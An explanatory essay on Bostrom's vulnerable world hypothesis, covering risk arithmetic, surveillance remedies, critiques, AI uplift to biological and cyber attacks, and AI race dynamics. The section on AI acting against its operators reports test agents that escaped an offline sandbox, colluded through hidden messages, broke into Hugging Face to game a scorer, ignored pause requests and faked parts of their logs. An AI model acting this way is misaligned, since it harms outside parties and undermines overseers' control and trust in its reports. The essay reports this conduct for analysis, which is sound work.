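- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

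Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Today, 15% of the population is about 1.2 billion people, more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less. Bostrom chose this threshold to identify disasters bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic government powers. It is well short of collapse or extinction, so the hypothesis could be true even if technology never causes either.

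Unlike the loose version, the exact version concerns a set of capabilities, so several inventions that are harmless separately could be ruinous together. It also requires that people attain those capabilities, since they do no damage otherwise.

### Four ways of being vulnerable

Easy nukes would be a *type-1* vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more damage a single use does, the harder the technology can be to use and still count as type-1. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, terrorist groups would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

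In a *type-2a* vulnerability, only a few powerful actors can cause devastation, but they have strong incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is a safe first strike. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could be fairly sure of hitting back after a nuclear attack, mainly because missile submarines were hard to find. He imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, one warhead's explosion destroys others over a much wider area, and nobody can detect a launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would then survive more or less intact, so each would have reason to attack out of fear of the other. The scenario has some historical basis, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled that at one stage of the Cold War his side knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

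In a *type-2b* vulnerability, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating even without a powerful actor. The example is a worse version of global warming, in which the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 °C instead of 3 °C. No individual driver or factory owner could cause this, and most would be acting for ordinary reasons such as money and convenience.

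Finally, in a *type-0* vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden danger that well-meaning people set off by accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might conceivably ignite the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project's calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. But Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, yielded 15 megatons when scientists had predicted about 6, and 8 at most. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

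He reserves type 0 for pure bad luck. If the project's leaders had known of a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first, he would class the result as type 2a, because rivalry would have driven them to take the risk. His clearer example of type 0 is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have analyzed this possibility and consider it negligible, but their analysis could contain a mistake, as it did with Castle Bravo.

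### A worked example

Type 1 is the easiest to quantify. If one success is enough to devastate civilization, and *N* people try each year, each succeeding independently with probability *p*, then the chance of devastation within the year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 1 person in 10 million would try to cause devastation, a world of 8 billion people contains 800 of them. If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^800, or about 0.03%, so devastation within the year is about 99.97% likely. If only 1 person in a billion would try, there are eight of them, and the chance of devastation drops to about 8%. The table also includes lower chances of success.

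| People who would try | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each | 0.01% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (800 people) | 99.97% | 55% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 million (80 people) | 55% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1 in a billion (8 people) | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |

The technology is equally destructive in every cell, but the risk ranges from near certainty to less than one in a thousand. Making success ten times harder has almost exactly the same effect as removing 90% of the people who would try. Showing that a technology could kill billions is therefore not enough to show that it is a black ball.

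Destructive power matters too. If each success killed a million people instead of devastating civilization, 800 people with a 1% chance each would kill about eight million a year on average. At that rate, it would take 150 years to reach 1.2 billion deaths. If the weapon were so easy to make that all 800 succeeded, they would kill 800 million in one year.

Even the table's lower figures imply a high risk over time, because they are yearly. If eight people each try every year with a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55% over a decade and 98% over fifty years.

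Nobody knows the real values. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is in a group that no punishment could deter, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. But a person who would like to destroy a city may never start, or may lack the patience to finish. The attempts would also not be independent, because a success could inspire imitators and a failure could alert the police.

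### Four ways of making the world safer

Each condition in the hypothesis suggests a way to avoid catastrophe. People could restrict technological development, change the motives of those who might do harm, police much more effectively, or establish strong global governance. Bostrom calls this *stabilizing* the world, and he thinks the first two options offer only limited protection.

Stopping all technological development would require an end to invention almost everywhere, which he considers unrealistic. He also thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers selective limits, such as discouraging research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly justify making bomb material easier to produce. More generally, he favours *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies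 and speeding up protective ones. This can delay the danger even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, but it doesn't solve the problem if defence stays much harder than attack.

Changing people's motives would do little to reduce type-1 risk. If one person is enough to devastate civilization, nearly everyone in the residual, the group willing to do it, would have to change. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut type-1 risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one willing person, a thousand, or more. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning four powers of ten, halving the residual makes a difference only when that number lies between the residual's new size and its old one, which happens about 7.5% of the time (log 2 ÷ 4).

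Motives matter more in type 2a, where only a few governments need to change. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In type 2b, small temptations are enough to cause disaster. Bostrom guesses that half the world's population would take part in a ruinous practice if it saved each of them as little as 1% of their income. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2%, this would help only where the saving was between 1% and 2%.

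#### Policing

This leaves the two expensive options. Against type 1, states would need to catch anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates what that could involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI systems analyze the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. The system would cost $140 per person a year, which he estimates at less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year.

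In the worked example, with 800 people trying and each having a 1% chance of success, the police would need to stop about 799 of every 800 attempts to bring the yearly risk down to 1%. Even then, the risk over a century would be 63%. The police could also lock up huge numbers of innocent people by mistake. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 80,000 innocent people if there were 800 plotters.

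#### Global governance

Surveillance at home doesn't stop governments from attacking each other. Bostrom notes that it could make this problem worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their citizens. Type 2a therefore calls for global governance strong enough to ban destructive uses of a technology by states and enforce the ban. Type 2b may need it as well, so that no state can leave the burden to others. Some type-1 threats would require both surveillance and global governance, because a pandemic could start in a single country that refused to monitor its citizens. Under the hypothesis, even a single superpower would be enough if it could impose its will on everyone else in an emergency.

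Bostrom argues that with both in place, most vulnerabilities would be under control and research could safely continue. Type 0 fits this claim least well. By his definition, even well-coordinated people would choose to go ahead, and a world government can misjudge a physics experiment as easily as a national government can.

#### What Bostrom does and doesn't recommend

He acknowledges that surveillance and world government could do great harm. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, allow an intolerant majority to impose its views and make everyone more guarded. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology captured it, the government might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

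He does not say whether the benefits outweigh this. He claims that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Critics often attribute to him the much stronger view that even a small probability would justify watching everyone on Earth. His paper's abstract invites this reading because it states, with little qualification, that a general ability to deal with such inventions would require real-time worldwide surveillance.

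He also does not say that civilization is doomed. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, devastation follows only if development continues and the semi-anarchic condition persists.

### Is technology like an urn?

In his later essay on wise optimism, Nielsen argues that whether a cheap, simple procedure is a recipe for ruin depends on its surroundings and on the order of discovery. The simplest version of the urn leaves this out, because each ball's colour is fixed independently of the others. A pathogen that would wipe out one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. Long-range nuclear missiles would be much less dangerous if somebody had built an effective missile shield before many countries deployed them. In his notes on Bostrom, Nielsen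 concludes that the danger belongs to a civilization's whole set of technologies, together with its laws and institutions. Fire, for example, is less dangerous when there are fire brigades and materials that don't burn.

Bostrom accepts much of this. He suggests giving the balls different textures, which offer some clue to their colour, and adding elastic bands, so that drawing one ball pulls out others. He also says vulnerabilities can open and close, since a good enough defence can end one. These changes don't affect the exact hypothesis, which is about sets of capabilities, but they make the urn suggest a fixed fate less strongly.

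They also weaken his statement that if there is a black ball, continued research will eventually reach it. That would follow if people were certain to empty the urn. According to Nielsen, there are far more possible technologies than anyone could explore, and most will never be discovered, so a black ball might stay in the urn forever. But people don't search at random. They use what they understand to decide where to look, and great power attracts them. Nielsen quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said he had felt "the glitter of nuclear weapons" himself.

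#### Could faster progress be safer?

If inventions can neutralize one another, slowing technological progress may be a mistake. Suppose an urn holds only two balls, a black one representing a destructive invention and another representing its antidote. Someone who draws one at a time has a 50% chance of getting the black ball first, while someone who draws both together always has the antidote. Some defenders of open societies conclude from such arguments that wide and rapid progress reduces the risk, provided that every dangerous invention has an antidote. Faster progress would also shorten any period in which people had a dangerous invention but not its antidote.

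Nielsen thinks there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what other technologies existed. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He takes self-replicating machines or organisms that spread out of control more seriously, because something similar has happened at least twice, when life began and when early microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen.

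An antidote must also be deployed after it is discovered. An attacker may need to release a new pathogen only once, in one city, whereas a vaccine protects the world only after somebody has manufactured and delivered billions of doses. Faster research does not necessarily speed up manufacturing or delivery. One could defend the argument for speed by counting something as an antidote only if it is cheap and quick enough to work in time, but that would make the argument circular.

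#### No one has found a black ball

The simplest objection is that nobody has shown a black ball exists. Each of Bostrom's main examples changes some fact about the real world or relies on an event that physicists consider practically impossible. In reality, nuclear bombs need rare materials, submarines are hard to find and the climate is less sensitive than it might have been. People have been protected by facts they didn't choose, but we can't infer from these examples how often such facts will be favourable.

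Nielsen replies by imagining a planet whose inhabitants have no reason to suspect that it could burn. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sand consists of magnesium grains thinly coated with magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have hardly any experience of fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Anyone who learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the sands and destroyed everything in its path. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilization could avoid disaster until it understood enough to destroy itself.

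A related argument is that if some simple arrangement of matter were ruinous, it would already have occurred by chance. Nielsen answers that chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, even over billions of years, while someone who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones.

He calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under the semi-anarchic condition. He sees a continuum of positions between the two and doubts that any ordinary experiment could decide the matter. The invention of a cheap device that wiped everyone out would refute the friendly view, but it would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

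The lack of an example is a good reason not to treat the vulnerable world hypothesis as established, but a much weaker reason to be confident that no invention would destroy civilization. That confidence would require a general explanation of why mass destruction could never become easy or would always have a remedy, and nobody has a well-supported one.

### Is the remedy worse?

Even people who take seriously the risk that an invention could destroy civilization may think a world government with total surveillance would be more dangerous. Governments have carried out many of the largest killings in history, often within their own borders, and a state with no rivals and no privacy for its opponents would be very hard to stop. It would have reason to develop the most dangerous weapons itself and to hold back technologies that could weaken its control, including useful defences. Bostrom mentions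 that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal as insurance against rebels.

Governments also don't always use their power well. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the problem of a safe first strike trivial to solve, since the authority could simply prohibit it. But many governments that could easily stop subsidizing fossil fuels have not done so, because the subsidies benefit groups with political influence. A larger state would not necessarily resist such pressure any better. Selective bans have a similar weakness, since a ban on laser enrichment would probably restrain a company that wants fuel for power stations more than a government that wants a bomb.

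One reply is that a type-1 black ball devastates civilization by default, so ordinary defences such as vaccines and masks must already have failed, and the only option left is to stop people in advance. This is true by definition, so it doesn't show whether a particular real danger, such as an engineered virus, is one that only surveillance could stop.

Bostrom himself replies that a surveillance system would take years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, so states could build the system in advance and keep it mostly switched off. He concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky, but thinks a careful project in calm times might still be safer than one that a frightened government rushes through in a crisis. To limit abuse, the system could require permission from several independent bodies and give officials only the information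 they need. Nielsen is more reluctant to accept such a regime and suspects that there are other solutions. But he also wonders whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while protecting liberties at least as well as today's societies do. He doesn't yet have a design, but he thinks there is a lot of room for improvement because past surveillance systems mostly served the regimes that ran them and had little outside oversight.

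Bostrom would begin with narrower measures. Governments could run background checks on people who work in certain laboratories, keep better track of dangerous materials, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own machines. He warns that such measures cover only some of the possible dangers and may not last. They are still easier to defend than the Panopticon, because they would make mass harm more difficult without putting everyone under surveillance.

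## Which barriers to mass harm AI lowers

The worked example gave each would-be attacker at most a 1% chance of success, but nobody knows the true figure. Killing huge numbers of people has so far been hard because it takes knowledge, practical skill, materials, money, time, usually other people's help, and enough secrecy to finish before the police intervene. AI affects some of these barriers much more than others, so its effect on the overall risk depends on which ones were stopping people.

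Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of learning what to do and then a 1% chance of carrying it out. The overall chance of success is 0.5%. Perfect advice would only double that to 1%, but help that raised the chance of carrying it out to 10% would raise the overall chance to 5%.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, its own laboratories and plenty of money, but failed at the second step. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo and hurt nobody, because they had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Their nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway two years later killed 13 people, far fewer than a competent attack could have killed.

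### Knowledge and practical skill

AI has most clearly lowered the knowledge barrier. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. In July OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology. Both companies described these steps as precautions, and neither claimed to have shown that a novice could make such a weapon with its model's help.

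Leading models outscore experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, but a high score doesn't show that a model can help beginners do the practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI gives beginners that help. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

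The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing all three central tasks, which 4 of 77 people did with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 did without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

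The other results were a little more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it.

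One problem was that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners were unlikely to notice. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the work by hand. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

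The trial does not establish how much later models help. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, became available only for the last two weeks. Better models and specialized tools can reduce some of the errors that held people back, such as wrong sequences. A trained biologist would also catch mistakes that these participants missed. But the organizers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

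Even a modest uplift could matter. In the earlier table, 80 people who each have a 0.1% chance of success create a yearly risk of 8%. An uplift of 1.4 times raises this to 11%, and one of 2.6 times raises it to 19%. If the prospect of help also doubled the number of people who try, the risk would reach 20% even with the smaller uplift. The trial could not measure that effect, because everyone in it had already signed up and was paid to attend.

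### Materials and money

There is much less reason to think AI lowers the barrier of materials. Advice can help someone find a supplier or a substitute, but it cannot enrich uranium. The AI researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that a biological attack still requires materials, specialized equipment, and practical know-how. To strengthen this barrier, they propose screening synthetic DNA orders more carefully and tracking access to dangerous materials.

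The need for hard-to-get materials is a much weaker barrier to computer attacks, which require little more than a computer and an internet connection. AI can replace the most expensive part of these attacks, the working time of experts. Attacks still cost money, because running many agents for days takes a great deal of computing power. But an attacker can rent that power by the hour, without having to recruit experts and trust them to keep a secret.

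### Time

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the best measurements of how AI shortens an attack. It built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", that takes 32 steps to take over completely. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

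A later version of the same model took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that a model can improve substantially between reports without a new release. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts, so the capability was not unique to one developer.

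AISI stressed that it had told the models to attack and had given them access to the network (quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). The simulations also had no defenders to notice an intruder and respond. AISI is building harder tests with active defences (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*). The results are therefore good evidence of danger to badly defended networks but weaker evidence of danger to well-defended ones. Taking over a company's computers is also very far from a catastrophe. Hacking would most plausibly cause mass death through attacks on power, water and other essential services, so the three successes at Cooling Tower are more worrying than the higher score on the company network.

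### When AI acts against its operators' wishes

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through long tasks by themselves) attacked an outside company although nobody had told them to. This attack doesn't fit our assumption so far that a person wants to do harm and AI helps.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how some AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The model mainly responsible was an experimental one that OpenAI never intended to release, and the tests ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible because their designers had made mistakes. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet,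 but they discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and they exploited flaws in the store to get online. Some then took control of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and gave others hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the rest.

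The agents wanted a passing score. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained them properly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack gained them nothing.

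Some agents recognized that they were going too far. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and risky, but served the goal. Another stopped to consider whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems, until a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. It is hard to blame the incident entirely on unclear instructions when some agents recognized the boundary and crossed it anyway.

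The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools to read it, and they say those tools were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. The numbers are therefore approximate, but OpenAI's account agrees with theirs on the main events.

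The damage was small. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) adds that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure, so OpenAI could still shut them down once it knew what was happening, which took a while. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using the package store to exchange messages, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realize how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

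Other companies have had similar problems. During a hacking exercise, Anthropic's model Claude attacked real computer systems that it treated as part of the exercise, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The instructions had wrongly stated that there was no internet access, so this looks more like an ordinary test setup mistake. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

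These incidents affect Bostrom's argument because they can happen without anyone wanting to cause devastation. In the formula for type-1 risk, *N* is the number of people who would try. An AI system that pursues a harmless-sounding goal by harmful means can add attempts even if *N* is zero. His closest category is type 0, the accidental kind. But physicists tested Castle Bravo once, while OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this one series of tests. With so many agents, even rare misbehaviour is likely to occur somewhere.

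That doesn't make a lethal version likely. The agents were trying to get a better score, which gave them no reason to kill anyone, and they had no access to anything lethal. The incident is strong evidence that agents can organize a large unauthorized operation, but much weaker evidence about how often such an operation would lead to serious harm.

### Accomplices and the risk of being caught

A person who plans mass murder usually needs helpers, any of whom may refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. AI agents could reduce this need for work done on a computer. The 700 agents in July divided up the work, shared what they learned and waited when another agent asked them to. They also disrupted one another's work, and some ignored requests to pause. An attacker who wanted a similar group would first need a model that would help with the attack, and safeguards on public models are supposed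 to prevent such help. OpenAI expects many other models to reach comparable capabilities soon, including open-source ones, whose safeguards users can remove.

The effect on detection is less clear, but some evidence suggests that AI can make an attack harder to trace. Hugging Face reported the July attack to the FBI without knowing who or what had carried it out, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the main intrusion. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small faked passages.

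But using AI also creates new evidence. Anyone who asks a commercial model for help sends the plan to a company that can monitor requests and report suspicious ones, whereas reading a library book alerts nobody. The July agents left thousands of messages and long written explanations of their reasoning, which let outsiders reconstruct much of the attack. A careful attacker could avoid this monitoring by running an open model on private computers. The net effect probably depends on how far open models lag behind the best commercial ones, and Kapoor and Narayanan put that gap at only a few months.

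### Is AI a normal technology?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the best-known case that AI will not overturn existing protections. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in part, that adoption is slow. Electric power took nearly forty years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Most of the tools that courts, hospitals and insurers use to predict people's behaviour still rely on decades-old statistical methods, partly because mistakes would have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world. However capable a system is, it can act only through the access and resources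 it has, and people can limit those.

Finally, they would put the main defences outside the model. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a sender who wants to sell shoes from one who wants to steal passwords, so they would rely more on email filters and secure accounts than on training the model to refuse.

Rapid progress does not refute the view that AI is a normal technology, since the argument is about how capabilities spread and what people do with them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) likewise warned readers not to adopt the view merely because GPT-5 had disappointed them. The events of 2026 are a better test of the argument's individual parts than of the argument as a whole.

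Slow adoption offers the least protection against deliberate harm. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted this in May 2026, writing that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process by which organizations adopt a technology. They based their view of misuse instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Slow adoption may even make things worse, because a criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while hospitals, schools and power companies take years to change. Kapoor and Narayanan list these organizations among the places at real risk.

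The July incident, two months after that reply, further challenges the claim about power. The agents began with only the permissions they needed to install software. They used their skill at finding flaws to gain administrator access at two companies, so their capability gave them power that nobody had granted. The original essay also held that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while they develop it, yet here an unreleased model attacked an outside company during a test. One could reply that giving thousands of agents real computers is already a kind of deployment, even inside a laboratory. This is reasonable, but it means that a company can cause outside harm before customers or regulators have had a chance to examine the product.

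The same events partly support the argument about defences. The agents got in through exposed passwords and flaws in ordinary software, and better security outside the model would have stopped at least some of them. But researchers who studied the attack think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Defenders can also lack access to the tools they need. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use the leading American models against the intruders and turned to Chinese ones.

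In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei argues that people have been fairly safe from biological attacks because ability and motive rarely occur together. Someone with the skill to make a dangerous pathogen has usually trained for years and has a career to lose, while the people most drawn to mass murder tend to lack the discipline and education. He fears that AI will remove this protection by guiding an ordinary person through the whole process over weeks or months, much as a technician helps a customer fix a computer over the phone. He wrote that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

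The trial by Hong and colleagues is compatible with a doubling but not a tripling, since its interval reached only 2.62. The two results need not conflict, because a test of planning on paper can show a larger benefit than eight weeks of laboratory work. The trial partly supports Amodei's fear, because beginners did get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. But the models often failed when beginners needed the right DNA fragments and reagents, so they could not reliably guide anyone through the whole process. Amodei runs a company that sells AI and also benefits from a reputation for caution, so his figures need independent confirmation.

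His argument about motive does not depend on the exact uplift, though. If only one person in ten million would try to cause devastation, and almost none of them now have the skill, a small increase in ability for all of them could matter more than a large increase among trained scientists. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that such a person still has to obtain the materials and do the work. Experiments could narrow this disagreement. The trial could be repeated with current models, more time and participants who have learned to use AI well, which would show whether practical skill is still the barrier it was in 2025. A separate exercise, in which trusted experts try to order restricted materials with AI's help, would test access to materials, which the first trial left out.

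## How competition drives progress and wears down caution

Companies and governments that have no wish to harm anyone can still create a catastrophic risk, because each is afraid of falling behind.

Competition is a positive-sum process. When one company makes a better battery, its rivals have to match it or cut their prices, and buyers gain either way. The same pressure makes companies unlikely to stop voluntarily. A company that stops improving its batteries loses its customers to one that carries on, and the new battery arrives anyway. Governments face similar pressure to keep developing weapons.

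### The race trap

In a *race trap*, each competitor gains by taking less care, although all would prefer that nobody did. Suppose developers A and B are working on the same technology, and each can be careful or fast. The table shows their gains in arbitrary units, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| A is fast | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

Both developers gain in every outcome. If B is careful, A gets 14 by going fast and 10 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 7 by going fast and 4 by being careful. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both go fast and get 7 each, although they would get 10 each if both were careful.

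Now suppose each developer that goes fast adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everyone's gains. If both go fast, the risk is 2% and each expects 98% of 7, or 6.86. A developer who switched to being careful would halve the risk but expect only 3.96. Going fast is also better when the rival is careful, with an expected gain of 13.86 instead of 10. If both went fast every year, a catastrophe would be more likely than not within 35 years.

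Developers could lose their lives in a catastrophe as well as their profits. If this further loss were 290 units for each developer, being careful would start to be the better choice against a fast rival, and at 386 units it would be the better choice against a careful rival too. These losses are only about 29 and 39 times the profit from careful development, so developers who believed the 1% figure might well slow down. If they thought the risk was a hundredth of that, the loss would have to be about a hundred times larger to make them slow down.

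The table leaves out losses to the rest of the world. If outsiders would lose a million units in a catastrophe, each fast choice makes them lose 10,000 on average, while the developer gains 3 or 4.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the risk of a shared catastrophe gives companies no reason to wait. In standard investment theory, a company should wait when a mistake would be very costly. But if a catastrophe would hit every competitor no matter who caused it, each one faces the same loss whether it races or waits. This argument holds if a rival would create the same danger anyway, but not in the game above, where a second fast developer adds to the risk.

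Researchers have also watched people play such games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a version in which a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The unsafe choice has a higher payoff in every round whatever the rival does, and its only drawback is that it raises the chance of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players responded to their opponents' earlier choices and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. A laboratory game is weak evidence about how executives or generals behave, but it suggests that recklessness depends on a player's position in the race as well as on character.

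### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

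Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut just makes a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

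More teams and more enmity therefore raise the chance of disaster. A larger μ lowers it, because winning then depends more on skill and less on skipping precautions. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to μ = 2, where the largest possible difference in skill gives twice the advantage of dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
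|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

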